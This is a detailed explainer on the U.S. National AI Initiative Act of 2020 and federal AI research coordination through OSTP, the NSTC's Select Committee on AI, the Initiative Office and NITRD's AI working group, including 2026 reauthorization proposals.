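# The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the role of the NITRD program in federal AI coordination

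## How federal AI research was coordinated before the Act

The U.S. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act) as Division E of the defense authorization law for fiscal 2021. The Act requires the President to run a government-wide program of AI research, education and coordination, the National AI Initiative, until January 1, 2031. It also requires the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set up an office and an interagency committee for the program. Before the Act, a 1991 statute already provided for a joint program on computing research across agencies, now called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD). Between 2016 and 2019, two Presidents added AI bodies and an AI initiative without new legislation.

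### Many budgets and a thin layer above them

Congress funds each federal department and agency for its own mission, and each runs its research and development (R&D) out of that budget rather than through a single research ministry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put total federal R&D funding at $179.5 billion for fiscal 2021 and found that five agencies provide most of it. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the need for coordination to the 1930s and 1940s, when the government greatly increased funding for existing and new science agencies, first to fight the Depression and then for the war. That need is greater for AI because so many agencies have a use for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 32 agencies that take part in the federal working group on AI research.

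Coordination here means that officials from different agencies compare plans, agree on priorities and tell one another what they are spending. It gives no one the power to move money between agencies.

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976, inside the Executive Office of the President, to advise the President on science and technology and to help lead and coordinate federal R&D. OSTP influences agencies' research mainly through the yearly budget cycle, which Blevins divides into four steps. First, OSTP asks agencies for their research priorities, then issues a joint memorandum on the administration's priorities with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget. Second, agencies draft their budgets with advice from OSTP, which does not review the drafts before they go to OMB. Third, OSTP joins OMB's review and comments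 on whether the proposals fit the priorities. Fourth, the President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices, though Congress can change any of them when it appropriates the money.

The second central body is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton created by Executive Order 12881 in November 1993. Formally, the President chairs it, and the Vice President, several Cabinet secretaries and the heads of the main science agencies are members. Clinton ordered all agencies to coordinate science and technology policy through the council and to share information about their R&D budget requests. The council only makes recommendations on those budgets to the OMB director. In practice, according to Blevins, it rarely meets with the President or Cabinet members present, and OSTP and agency staff do the work.

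Three levels of groups below the council do that work. Committees cover broad fields such as technology, the environment or STEM education, and direct the groups beneath them. Subcommittees cover narrower subjects, such as advanced manufacturing or quantum information science. Interagency working groups bring together technical experts from the agencies, who supply the detailed knowledge for joint plans. Although the council has Cabinet-level status, the members of its committees and subcommittees are generally sub-Cabinet officials and people junior to them.

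The whole coordination layer costs little. The NSTC has no appropriation, so participating agencies contribute to its running costs, and OSTP's account of their contributions is informally called the "Pass the Hat" report. Blevins puts the contributions at about $12 million for fiscal 2010 and $18 million for fiscal 2018. The larger figure is roughly 0.01 percent of the R&D total for fiscal 2021. OSTP itself had only 19 full-time equivalent staff on its own payroll in 2018, its lowest level since at least 1993. It fills the gap with "detailees", civil servants on loan whose home agencies go on paying them. In February 2020 it had 34 detailees and 25 political and career staff.

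People have long disagreed about whether such a light arrangement can work. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, some experts believed the NSTC had too little authority over the agencies, and some scientists wanted the OSTP director to have more say in budget decisions. GAO has been more concerned with follow-through. From 2013 to 2021, it published a series of reports on OSTP's coordination work that recommended ways to track whether agencies were making progress toward shared goals. The problem has persisted through several administrations. In June 2026, GAO still had four priority recommendations open for OSTP, and it highlighted planning and tracking progress toward national goals as one of two areas needing attention (GAO, 2026).

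### Statute, executive order and charter

OSTP and the NSTC stand on different legal footings, and the footing determines who can end them.

Congress established OSTP by statute in 1976 so that only Congress could abolish it. Earlier White House science boards had no basis in law, and Presidents often disbanded them, then formed new ones when they needed advice again. The 1976 law was a response to President Nixon's decision to abolish the whole advisory structure. But the law specifies only a few positions, which a President can leave empty, and each President decides how to organize the rest of the office. In February 2023, all of OSTP's Senate-confirmed associate director posts were vacant.

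The NSTC exists by executive order, a President's written direction to the executive branch, so any President could abolish it by signing another. But it has survived every change of administration since 1993, which suggests that Presidents find it useful, or at least see no reason to abolish it. Executive orders on AI have been less durable. President Biden's order of October 2023 placed more than 100 requirements on agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

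A third kind of body exists only by charter. Clinton's executive order allows the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) to work through committees, task forces and interagency groups. The council creates each one by adopting a charter, a document of a few pages that sets out the group's purpose, tasks and members. It can reshape or dissolve a group the same way, without a vote in Congress or a new executive order. Often a group ends without any action by the council because its charter expires. A general charter from around 2020 gave nearly all of the council's committees and subcommittees the same end date, December 31, 2021.

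Coordination can rest on both statute and executive authority, because Congress sometimes creates a duty and lets the President choose who performs it. The America COMPETES Act of 2007, for example, called for a President's Council on Innovation and Competitiveness but let the President designate an existing body for the role. George W. Bush chose the NSTC's Committee on Technology, which then had a statutory duty but still existed under White House authority. The White House later filled the committee role in the AI Act the same way.

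### The AI bodies of 2016 and 2018

The Obama administration chartered the National Science and Technology Council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in May 2016 and placed it under the Committee on Technology. In a report that October, the council said the subcommittee was meant to coordinate between agencies, provide technical and policy advice, and monitor AI in industry, research and government.

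The subcommittee was a broad policy forum more than a research committee. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from Garris's time as co-chair, lists seven functions. The subcommittee was to support NITRD's coordination of research and publish a research plan, but also to coordinate the government's own use of AI, work on standards, privacy and education, and report on how agencies and companies were applying the technology. Its members came from 19 departments and agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the CIA, and from seven White House offices. The Commerce and State Departments co-chaired it with OSTP.

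OSTP and its partners held five public workshops between late May and early July 2016, and the October report made 23 recommendations. A task force under NITRD wrote the companion volume on research, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), at the subcommittee's request. The practice of an AI policy body requesting a plan and a NITRD group writing it therefore predates the Act by four years.

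The subcommittee's charter ran only to July 31, 2017. By the summer of 2018, NITRD was describing the subcommittee as "recently reconstituted", so it had probably lapsed, or at least become inactive, after the change of President.

On May 10, 2018, the Trump administration added a more senior body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Michael Kratsios, then the President's deputy assistant for technology policy, said it would align research priorities across agencies and improve the planning of federal AI investments (Edwards, 2018, *White House Forms New Select Committee to Coordinate Federal AI R&D Initiatives*). The National Science and Technology Council established the committee by charter, without an act of Congress or a new executive order.

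The charter reserved seats for six agency officials:

- the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology
- the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering
- the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research
- the Under Secretary of Energy for Science
- the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of academic computer science
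- the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies

The remaining members represented OSTP, the National Security Council, OMB and OMB's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer. OSTP, NSF and DARPA were co-chairs. The members ran large research budgets and were a much narrower group than the 2016 subcommittee. Neither NASA nor the health agencies had a reserved seat, but the co-chairs could bring in other agencies as needed.

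The Select Committee's charter gave it five tasks, all involving coordination. It was to help agencies plan AI research together; to identify priorities, including those critical to national security, and recommend them to the NSTC; to encourage agency programs and partnerships with universities and companies; to look for ways to improve federal datasets and give outside researchers access to data and computing power; and to work with the other NSTC committees. The charter's task list did not give it authority to approve, veto or shift an agency's spending. According to a 2018 White House fact sheet, unclassified federal R&D spending on AI and related technologies had grown by over 40 percent since 2015, and nearly all of that growth must have come before the committee existed.

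DARPA is no longer a co-chair. GAO reported in 2025 that the OSTP director shares the chair with an official from Commerce, NSF or the Department of Energy, with the second seat rotating yearly among the three. The Act prescribed the same arrangement for its interagency committee.

The Select Committee first met on June 27, 2018. Members spent much of the meeting sharing news about the Energy Department's new Summit supercomputer, the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and a research partnership between DARPA and NSF. More importantly, they made the Machine Learning Subcommittee their operating arm and, with OSTP, approved a new working group on AI research under NITRD (the AI working group), which would report to both NITRD's own subcommittee and the Machine Learning Subcommittee. Both subcommittees already existed, although Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s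 AI Committee Will Focus On* presented them as creations of that meeting.

The Machine Learning Subcommittee resumed under different leaders, who came from OSTP, NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The State Department no longer provided a chair. The subcommittee, previously a forum on AI policy in general, had become the working level of a research committee.

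The second meeting, on November 30, 2018, is a fair example of how the system worked. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), senior officials described what their own agencies had launched, such as DARPA's AI Next research campaign and an NSF program to give researchers access to cloud computing. They also discussed public comments on the 2016 strategic plan. They then gave instructions to the subcommittee and the AI working group, and told the working group to draft the new plan and a method for tracking whether agencies carried it out.

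### The American AI Initiative

Until early 2019, this coordination rested on charters. President Trump gave AI policy a firmer basis on February 11, 2019, when he signed Executive Order 13859 (White House, *Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The order launched the American AI Initiative and made the Select Committee responsible for coordinating it. This initiative is separate from the National AI Initiative, which Congress ordered almost two years later.

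The White House's *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* announced five areas of emphasis, which Pharma's Almanac summarized in *Trump Signs Executive Order Launching the American AI Initiative*. The first was R&D investment, where agencies were to prioritize AI and report better on what they spent. The second was infrastructure, where they were to make federal data, algorithms and computing power easier for researchers to use. The third was governance, where OSTP and others were to draft general guidelines for safe and ethical AI. The fourth was workforce education and training, and the fifth was work with other countries, so long as it did not compromise American interests. By January 2020, the White House page *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* described the third area as removing barriers to AI innovation, a slight shift in emphasis.

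The order had no specific budget behind it, as Detrick (2019) noted in *Trump Set to Announce ‘American Artificial Intelligence Initiative’* on the morning of the signing. A President cannot appropriate funds by executive order, so agencies had to find the research money within their own budgets or ask Congress for more, through the same budget cycle in which OSTP advises and others decide. Later Presidents could also revoke the order, but Biden left it in place, and in September 2025 GAO still counted it among six executive orders that place AI requirements on federal agencies.

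## What the Act set up: the Initiative, its Office and its committee

### From H.R. 6216 to the defense bill

The Act started as a separate House bill, H.R. 6216, a year after Trump's order on the American AI Initiative. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced it on March 12, 2020, with three Republicans and two Democrats as co-sponsors. As introduced, the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) opens with nine findings, including that the government lacked a clear understanding of what AI could do and that many researchers had limited access to good data and computing power.

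Congress included a revised version of H.R. 6216 in the annual defense authorization bill as Division E. President Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI research, and Congress completed its override on January 1, 2021. Some secondary accounts wrongly report that Trump signed the bill.

The codified text, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), differs from the bill on several points that matter for coordination:

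| Subject | H.R. 6216, March 2020 | The Act, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Include maximizing the benefits of AI for all Americans | Coordination among civilian, defense and intelligence agencies instead |
| Agency heads who may carry out the Initiative | All except the head of the Defense Department | All |
| Limits on intelligence matters | None in the section creating the Initiative | Several |
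| End date | None in the section creating the Initiative | January 1, 2031 |
| Committee members | 18 named agencies and offices, plus any the OSTP director adds | No named agencies |
| Rotating co-chair | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSF or Energy | Commerce, NSF or Energy |
| The Office's public outreach | Conferences, educational events and a public website | Regular outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights groups |

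The bill gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence places on the committee. The final text goes further by making the coordination of civilian, defense and intelligence research one of the Initiative's purposes. But it is less specific about who must take part. It omits the bill's list of 18 participants, which Congress could have used to check attendance.

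### The Initiative

Section 9411 requires the President to establish and carry out the Initiative. Its purposes are to keep the United States in the lead in AI research and development, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI in government and business, and to prepare the workforce for AI across the economy. It is also meant to coordinate the AI research of the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so "that each informs the work of the others."

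The Act defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Both a weather-forecasting model and a chatbot could qualify.

The Act lists eight kinds of activity to serve these purposes. First, the President must support AI research through grants, test facilities and access to data and computing. The second activity is education and training, from primary school to the workplace, and the third is programs that bring computer scientists together with people from fields such as law, psychology and ethics. The other five are planning between agencies, public outreach, use of existing federal investments, a network of AI research institutes, and cooperation with allies. The 2020 bill had ten activities, but Congress dropped the separate items on voluntary standards and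 on partnerships with industry and universities. "Standards engagement" remains as part of interagency planning.

The Initiative is therefore a name for work that agencies do, mostly with their own money. It is not an organization and has no budget of its own. The President carries it out through the Initiative Office, the Interagency Committee and any agency heads the President considers appropriate. Sections 9411 to 9413, which create the Initiative and its two coordinating bodies, authorize no funds for any of them.

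The Act protects intelligence work from interference by the Initiative. The Initiative may not affect intelligence sources and methods, and the Director of National Intelligence decides what would count as doing so. Nothing in the Act changes any official's authority over intelligence, and no one working for the Initiative may approve, direct or interfere with an intelligence operation or change the classification of intelligence information. Together with the fourth purpose, these limits mean that the intelligence agencies can take part in the Initiative and share what they learn from research, but the Initiative cannot compel them to.

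### The Initiative Office

Section 9412 requires the OSTP director to "establish or designate" a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office and to appoint someone to run it. The head of the Office has four duties:

- to give technical and administrative support to the Interagency Committee and to an outside advisory committee
- to be the point of contact on federal AI activities for agencies, companies, universities, state governments and others
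- to conduct regular public outreach
- to promote agencies' access to the technologies, best practices and expertise that come out of the Initiative

This is a secretariat. Its head can inform, arrange and encourage, but cannot instruct an agency to do anything or approve what it spends.

The Office is also supposed to rely largely on borrowed staff. It must have "sufficient staff", with no number specified, including staff on loan from the agencies "described in" the subsection on committee membership. In the 2020 bill, those were the 18 agencies and offices on the list. Congress later deleted the list but kept the cross-reference, which now covers whichever agencies have agreed to join the committee, and no particular agency is required to lend staff.

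The Office is funded in a similar way. Each year the OSTP director must estimate how much money the Office needs and send Congress the figure with the President's budget, along with an agreed summary of what each agency will contribute. This arrangement resembles the "Pass the Hat" system that funds the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC).

The funding provision concerns the "Initiative Coordination Office", which the Act neither creates nor defines. Congress almost certainly meant the Initiative Office, the only office that section 9412 deals with. The same words appear in the March 2020 bill, and the mistake remains in a later edition, the U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, which the Government Publishing Office certified in August 2025. It probably has no practical effect, though an administration that did not want to produce the estimate could cite the mistake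 as a reason not to.

OSTP opened the Office in January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Its first director was Lynne Parker, a computer scientist and deputy chief technology officer who worked at OSTP under both Trump and Biden, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. The White House announcement put the Office in charge of "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy and called it the central hub for AI research and policymaking across the government, but Section 9412 provides for neither role. A President can assign the Office work beyond the four duties Congress requires, but the next President can take that work away.

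### "Establish or designate"

The committee has more to do than any other part of the structure. Section 9413 requires the OSTP director, acting through the NSTC, to "establish or designate" an Interagency Committee to coordinate federal programs that support the Initiative. The director could therefore create a new committee or give the job to an existing one.

The Act specifies who chairs the committee, in the arrangement that the Select Committee now follows, and lets the OSTP director pick the rotating co-chair. An agency becomes a member only if the OSTP director and the head of that agency both agree, so either can keep the agency out.

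In January 2021, the White House announced that the Select Committee, the senior body it had created in 2018, "is being expanded and made permanent" and would serve as the interagency body to which the Act refers. GAO's 2025 description suggests that the committee's work did expand. That work includes education, workforce training and collaboration with civil society and allies, which is closer to the Act's list of activities than to the five research tasks in the 2018 charter.

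The claim that the Select Committee was "made permanent" is harder to defend. Its name does not appear in sections 9401 to 9414, which cover the Initiative, both coordinating bodies and the advisory committee. An OSTP director who wanted to replace it could designate another NSTC body, such as the Machine Learning Subcommittee, and arrange for its chairs to match those specified in section 9413. The Select Committee would then have no statutory role, and the NSTC could dissolve it like any other chartered group. Section 9413 does not require anyone to notify Congress of the change.

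The director must keep a committee in the role while the Initiative lasts, but the Initiative has an end date. Perhaps the White House meant only that the Select Committee no longer depended on a short-lived charter. That would be an improvement over 2018, because the director now has a legal reason to renew it, but the committee is still far from permanent.

The White House similarly claimed that the American AI Initiative's five lines of effort were "now codified into law." All five subjects appear in some form among the Act's eight activities, but Congress created a new Initiative with its own purposes and did not write the 2019 executive order into the statute. A President could therefore revoke the order without changing the Act.

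### The Office and the Select Committee in 2025 and 2026

The legal duties are still in force. Sections 9412 and 9413 read the same in the 2025 edition of the U.S. Code as they did in 2021. It is much less clear whether anyone is carrying out those duties.

In September 2025, GAO listed the Office and the Select Committee among ten groups with a role in federal AI work. It described the Office as part of OSTP, with a director and staff on loan from agencies, and said the Office supports the Select Committee. These descriptions closely follow the statute and don't include a director's name, a headcount or a recent meeting. OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors but commented in writing.

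A November 2026 copy of the main page of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) mentions neither the Initiative Office nor the Select Committee. It features a report on the future of American science, an international declaration launched in Kyoto that October and six policy memoranda. The omission is weak evidence of inactivity, because a committee of officials can work without appearing on a front page. Still, it is a noticeable change from January 2021, when the White House designed a seal for the Office, showing an eagle emerging from a neural network, and explained the meaning of each part.

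The budget cannot settle the question either, because Congress funds all of OSTP through a single account and generally does not divide the money by activity. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing, lists 24 full-time equivalent staff for OSTP as a whole in fiscal 2025, an estimated 33 in fiscal 2026, and the same number requested for 2027, on a flat budget of about $8 million a year. These figures exclude staff on loan. The yearly funding estimate under section 9412 ought to fill the gap, but the committee's summary of OSTP's 2027 request does not mention one.

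The news story *AI Select Committee Discusses Regulatory Efforts on R&D At Inaugural Meeting* (Jackson, 2026) is dated July 22, 2026, but the Select Committee held its inaugural meeting in June 2018. The website most likely put a new date on an old article, so the story is probably not evidence of recent committee activity.

The public records found for 2025 and 2026 do not name a current director of the Office, give the size of its staff or document a meeting of the Select Committee. Both bodies may be working without publicity, and the Act does not require the committee to publish its minutes. But an outsider cannot confirm that they are working, which is itself a problem for an office whose statutory duties include being a point of contact and conducting regular public outreach.

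### Who leads AI policy

The White House has also been active on AI policy in the same period, but this work is separate from the Initiative's. The central document is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which followed from an executive order that January. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that Michael Kratsios, by then the OSTP director, and David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, helped write it. Another senior adviser, Sriram Krishnan, worked on a national framework for AI until he left at the end of June 2026, a departure that Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) had reported earlier that month.

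Most of what these officials worked on lies outside the Act. The Action Plan covers data center permits, the electricity grid, export controls and diplomacy as well as research. "Czar" is an informal title for a presidential adviser, and sections 9411 to 9413 do not provide for such a post. An adviser can also draft an executive order without the Interagency Committee's agreement.

Kratsios links the two kinds of work. As OSTP director, he must co-chair the Interagency Committee and appoint the head of the Initiative Office. He is also an Assistant to the President, a position that needs no Senate confirmation and lets him give confidential advice. In testimony to Congress, Kratsios (2026) said that his office coordinates how the administration carries out the Action Plan. Some of that work is, in effect, research coordination. For example, the plan recommends that NSF, DARPA and a NIST center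 for testing AI models prioritize research on how AI systems work and how to keep them under human control. The Select Committee would be a natural place to divide up such work, but OSTP can also contact the three agencies directly, so its activity does not show that the committee is active.

### Congress returns to the Act

Kratsios gave that testimony on January 14, 2026, as the only witness at a hearing of the House Science Committee's research subcommittee. The committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) says the hearing was meant to inform legislation to reauthorize the Act. Its questions for the hearing were mostly about the Action Plan, including how OSTP was coordinating with agencies to implement it. Its background entry on OSTP says the Act gave OSTP the job of coordinating the Initiative, but doesn't mention the Office or the Interagency Committee. AIP reported that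 Kratsios used the hearing to defend the administration's attempts to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

Outside groups also saw uses for reauthorization beyond repairing the coordinating bodies. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Written Submission for the Record* (2026) discussed it as a way to give programs that depend heavily on executive coordination a durable basis in law, such as AI evaluations and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to the Select Committee, which has had duties set by statute since 2021 and still depends on the White House for its existence.

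The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, has advanced furthest of the bills to amend the Act. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the research subcommittee, introduced it on June 18, 2026. Its official title describes it as a bill to amend the 2020 Act by establishing a center on AI. The full House Science Committee approved it later that month by 29 votes to 0.

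The committee worked from a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would add definitions to the Act, including "artificial intelligence model" and "foreign adversary", and a new section 5304. That section would give a legal basis to NIST's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would test advanced AI systems for security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers and would have no regulatory power. The amendment uses the center's new name in the section itself but its old name in the table of contents.

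The main doubt was about funding. The substitute would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, up from at most $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

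The substitute does not change the sections on the Initiative Office and the Interagency Committee. The three amendments adopted in committee concern standards for AI agents, research on explaining AI systems, and trends in AI that conducts AI research.

One clause could still affect the committee indirectly. It would require the center's director to be included in "any interagency process" on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and would let the director send recommendations directly to OSTP and the National Security Council. Because OSTP is part of the Executive Office, the director could reasonably claim a right to attend the Select Committee whenever it discussed policy. A NIST official would then have a legal guarantee of participation, which the Act gives to no agency. Whether the clause covers meetings purely about research is debatable.

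H.R. 9363 was one of ten AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in June, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin* from the following month. Judging by the committee's summaries, the other nine cover topics such as shared computing for researchers, education and data center energy use, and none would revise the Office or the Interagency Committee.

Two broader proposals from 2026 also use the Act mainly as the place to put the testing center. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, drafted the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. Both would put the center in the same new section 5304. The discussion draft also has a part on interagency coordination,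 but its headings tie that coordination to testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems.

The research subcommittee held another AI hearing on December 1, 2026. Its subject, according to the title of the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), was how AI is improving American lives and advancing discovery. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

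## NITRD and its AI working group: legal basis and chain of command

### The computing statute

The law behind NITRD is almost thirty years older than the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2016), several agencies had high-performance computing programs in the early 1990s, but no central body planned them together. Congress responded by passing the High-Performance Computing Act in December 1991. It has since expanded that law's central provision, now section 5511 of title 15, to cover most kinds of computing research.

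Congress widened the program in stages. It added research on the internet in 1998, and in 2007 it told the OSTP director to sort the program's work into subject categories called Program Component Areas. Congress made the biggest changes in a January 2017 law that the U.S. Code lists as the NITRD Modernization Act of 2016. The law replaced "high-performance computing" with "networking and information technology" in most of the text, added subjects such as big data and human-computer interaction, and wrote into the statute the program's present name, which its staff office had used since July 2005. In August 2022, Congress added the purpose of improving security for the systems in which universities and nonprofits keep sensitive data from federally funded research.

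Section 5511, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives the program 16 purposes. They range from long-term research on networking and information technology to cybersecurity, student training and researchers' access to some of the world's most advanced computers. The President must implement the program, and the OSTP director must:

- set goals and priorities for federal research and education in the field
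- establish the Program Component Areas and identify "Grand Challenges", which are hard scientific or engineering problems for the program to address
- provide for coordination among the participating agencies and, where practicable, with other agencies, universities, companies and foreign partners
- report to Congress each year
- encourage and monitor agencies' efforts to give the program enough money and management attention
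- consult researchers, states, industry and users of advanced computers

The director can encourage agencies to spend more but cannot make them. The program also has no money of its own. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress in 2017 deleted the authorizations of appropriations for NSF, NASA and Energy Department work under the program.

Unlike the Act, Section 5511 has no end date. It also names 11 departments and agencies whose computing programs the yearly report must cover, whereas the Act names no agency as a member of its committee. Being named does not guarantee participation or funding. The Environmental Protection Agency is one of the 11, but the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), the program's latest annual report, does not list it as a participating agency. The supplement shows the agency's NITRD spending falling from $5 million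 in fiscal 2025 to zero in the 2026 request.

### How AI comes under the statute

Section 5511 doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence", but it covers AI through the definition of "networking and information technology" in section 5503. That definition includes high-end computing and information technologies, "special purpose and experimental systems", applications software and the management of large data sets. A modern AI model fits several parts of this definition because it is software that developers train on large data sets, usually with high-end computers. The program's purposes also include research on algorithms for all fields of science.

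Congress had reason to pass the Act even if the computing statute already covered AI. The Act adds things that section 5511 lacks, such as a network of AI research institutes and a committee just for AI, and Congress often passes a specific law on top of a general one.

Practice also supports the broad reading. In 2016, NITRD had seven Program Component Areas, none of them for AI. It now has 12, including one for AI, although Congress did not mention AI when it rewrote the statute in 2017. OSTP and the agencies added the AI area under the director's general power to establish areas. NITRD's authority to coordinate AI research therefore does not depend on the Act and will not lapse with the Initiative in 2031. But a future director could remove the AI area as easily as it was added.

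### Four things called "NITRD"

People use "NITRD" for the program as a whole and for three groups of people who help run it.

| Part | What it consists of | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Agencies' computing research and its coordination | Section 5511 |
| The NITRD Subcommittee | Senior officials from 23 member agencies, OSTP and OMB | NSTC charter |
| The National Coordination Office | Support staff | NSTC charters; not named in section 5511 |
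| The working groups | Agency experts on one subject each | Decisions of NSTC bodies |

The program's budget is only a sum. For 2026, the agencies' separate requests for computing research came to $7.8 billion.

The NITRD Subcommittee manages the program. According to NITRD's *Organization*, it meets in person three times a year, and its co-chairs are the director of the Coordination Office and an agency representative whom OSTP picks. The subcommittee sits under the NSTC's Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise, which the council created in July 2018. A decade ago it was under the Committee on Technology, according to the National Science Foundation's fiscal 2016 budget request. The council could move the subcommittee because section 5511 requires agency heads to work "through" the NSTC on plans and reviews but does not specify a subcommittee for the program.

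In March 2025, NITRD had ten interagency working groups below the subcommittee, on subjects such as privacy, robotics and wireless spectrum, according to its list of working group leaders. It also had several smaller or temporary groups, including one on digital twins, which are computer models of particular physical objects.

### The National Coordination Office

The Coordination Office supports all of these groups by preparing the annual report and other documents, maintaining the website and organizing meetings. The OSTP director appoints its head. The office dates from September 1992, nine months after the High-Performance Computing Act.

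The office has little basis in law. The Congressional Research Service says that NSTC charters and "legislation" recognize the office's role, but does not cite a statutory provision. A 1997 executive order directed the office's director to assist a presidential advisory committee on information technology, but the order did not create the office, and the committee was due to end in 2005. An OSTP director could probably close the office or merge it with another without violating section 5511, as long as someone still did the coordinating and reporting.

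The office's funding is more settled than its legal status. Each member agency pays in proportion to its average reported NITRD investment over five years, with a minimum of $25,000, according to NITRD's guide for prospective members. In return, members approve the office's budget, help choose the Program Component Areas and can hold leadership posts. Agencies that participate without becoming members can join the discussions for free.

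The office's current head is harder to identify. According to NITRD's short biography *Kirk Dohne*, Dohne became acting director in December 2024 after holding senior posts at NIST. By March 2025, he was also co-chairing the NITRD Subcommittee with Joydip Kundu. NITRD's page about the office also lists him as acting director, but it is undated, so it does not confirm that he still held the post in late 2026. The opening pages of the May 2026 budget supplement name the NSTC's chair and executive director but not the Coordination Office or its head.

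However, someone is doing the Coordination Office's work. The budget supplement came out, although a year after the budget it accompanies, and someone had rewritten the AI working group's web page by late October 2026. The Coordination Office, which section 5511 does not require, has thus left clearer signs of recent activity than the Initiative Office, which the Act requires.

### How a Program Component Area works

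A Program Component Area is a budget reporting category. Agency heads periodically review the list of areas through the NSTC. In its budget request to OMB, each agency must identify which of its computing activities contribute to the areas and the amount requested for each activity. NITRD then publishes the totals by agency and by area.

Agencies count each dollar in only one area, based on the main purpose of the work. For the 2026 request, for example, the Department of Homeland Security reported $8.7 million in the AI area. Another $34.9 million, four-fifths of its AI-related total, was in other areas, nearly all of it in cybersecurity.

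For this reason, the supplement gives two figures for AI in the 2026 request. The AI area alone is $1.834 billion, and the National Science and Technology Council puts AI research across all areas at $2.8 billion. NSF has the largest share of the AI area, at $412 million, followed by the Defense Department (excluding DARPA) and the Energy Department (excluding its nuclear security agency).

The President proposed cutting funding for the AI area by 22 percent from the 2025 estimate and for NITRD as a whole by 33 percent. Congress may have appropriated different amounts. The categories show such a shift in priorities but give NITRD no control over it.

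### The AI working group

GAO dates the AI working group to July 2018, just after the Select Committee and OSTP approved it. NITRD describes the group's job as coordinating federal AI research across 32 participating agencies. That is more than NITRD's 23 members because an agency can join a working group without paying for membership. Many participants probably have little AI research to report, since only 18 agencies or parts of agencies have funding in the AI category of the 2026 budget request.

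In its 2025 report, GAO described the AI working group's members as senior representatives of the 23 member agencies, OSTP and OMB. NITRD describes the membership of its subcommittee in almost the same words, so GAO most likely applied the description to the wrong body.

In October 2026, the group had four co-chairs, from the Energy Department's Office of Science, NASA's Ames Research Center, NSF and NIST. They were a program manager, the leader of a data science group and two senior advisers. People at this level know the research well and can spot when two agencies are about to fund the same thing, but they need their superiors' backing to commit their agencies to a new program.

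In the formal chain of command, the working group reports to the NITRD Subcommittee, the subcommittee to the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise, and that committee to the NSTC. This chain connects the group to section 5511.

The AI working group can also be given tasks by two bodies outside NITRD, the Select Committee and its operating arm, the Machine Learning Subcommittee. They did this in 2018, when they wanted a new strategic plan. The Machine Learning Subcommittee reports to the Committee on Technology, a different parent committee from NITRD's, so the two chains of command meet only at the top of the NSTC.

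The group could in principle receive conflicting instructions, but OSTP heads both lines of authority, so its director could settle a disagreement. The director co-chairs the Select Committee, appoints the head of the Coordination Office and chooses the agency official who co-chairs the NITRD Subcommittee. The budget supplement also lists Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, as chair of the NSTC, a role that formally belongs to the President.

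### "Super Intelligence" and the missing tasks

The group is now called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. The new name follows from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

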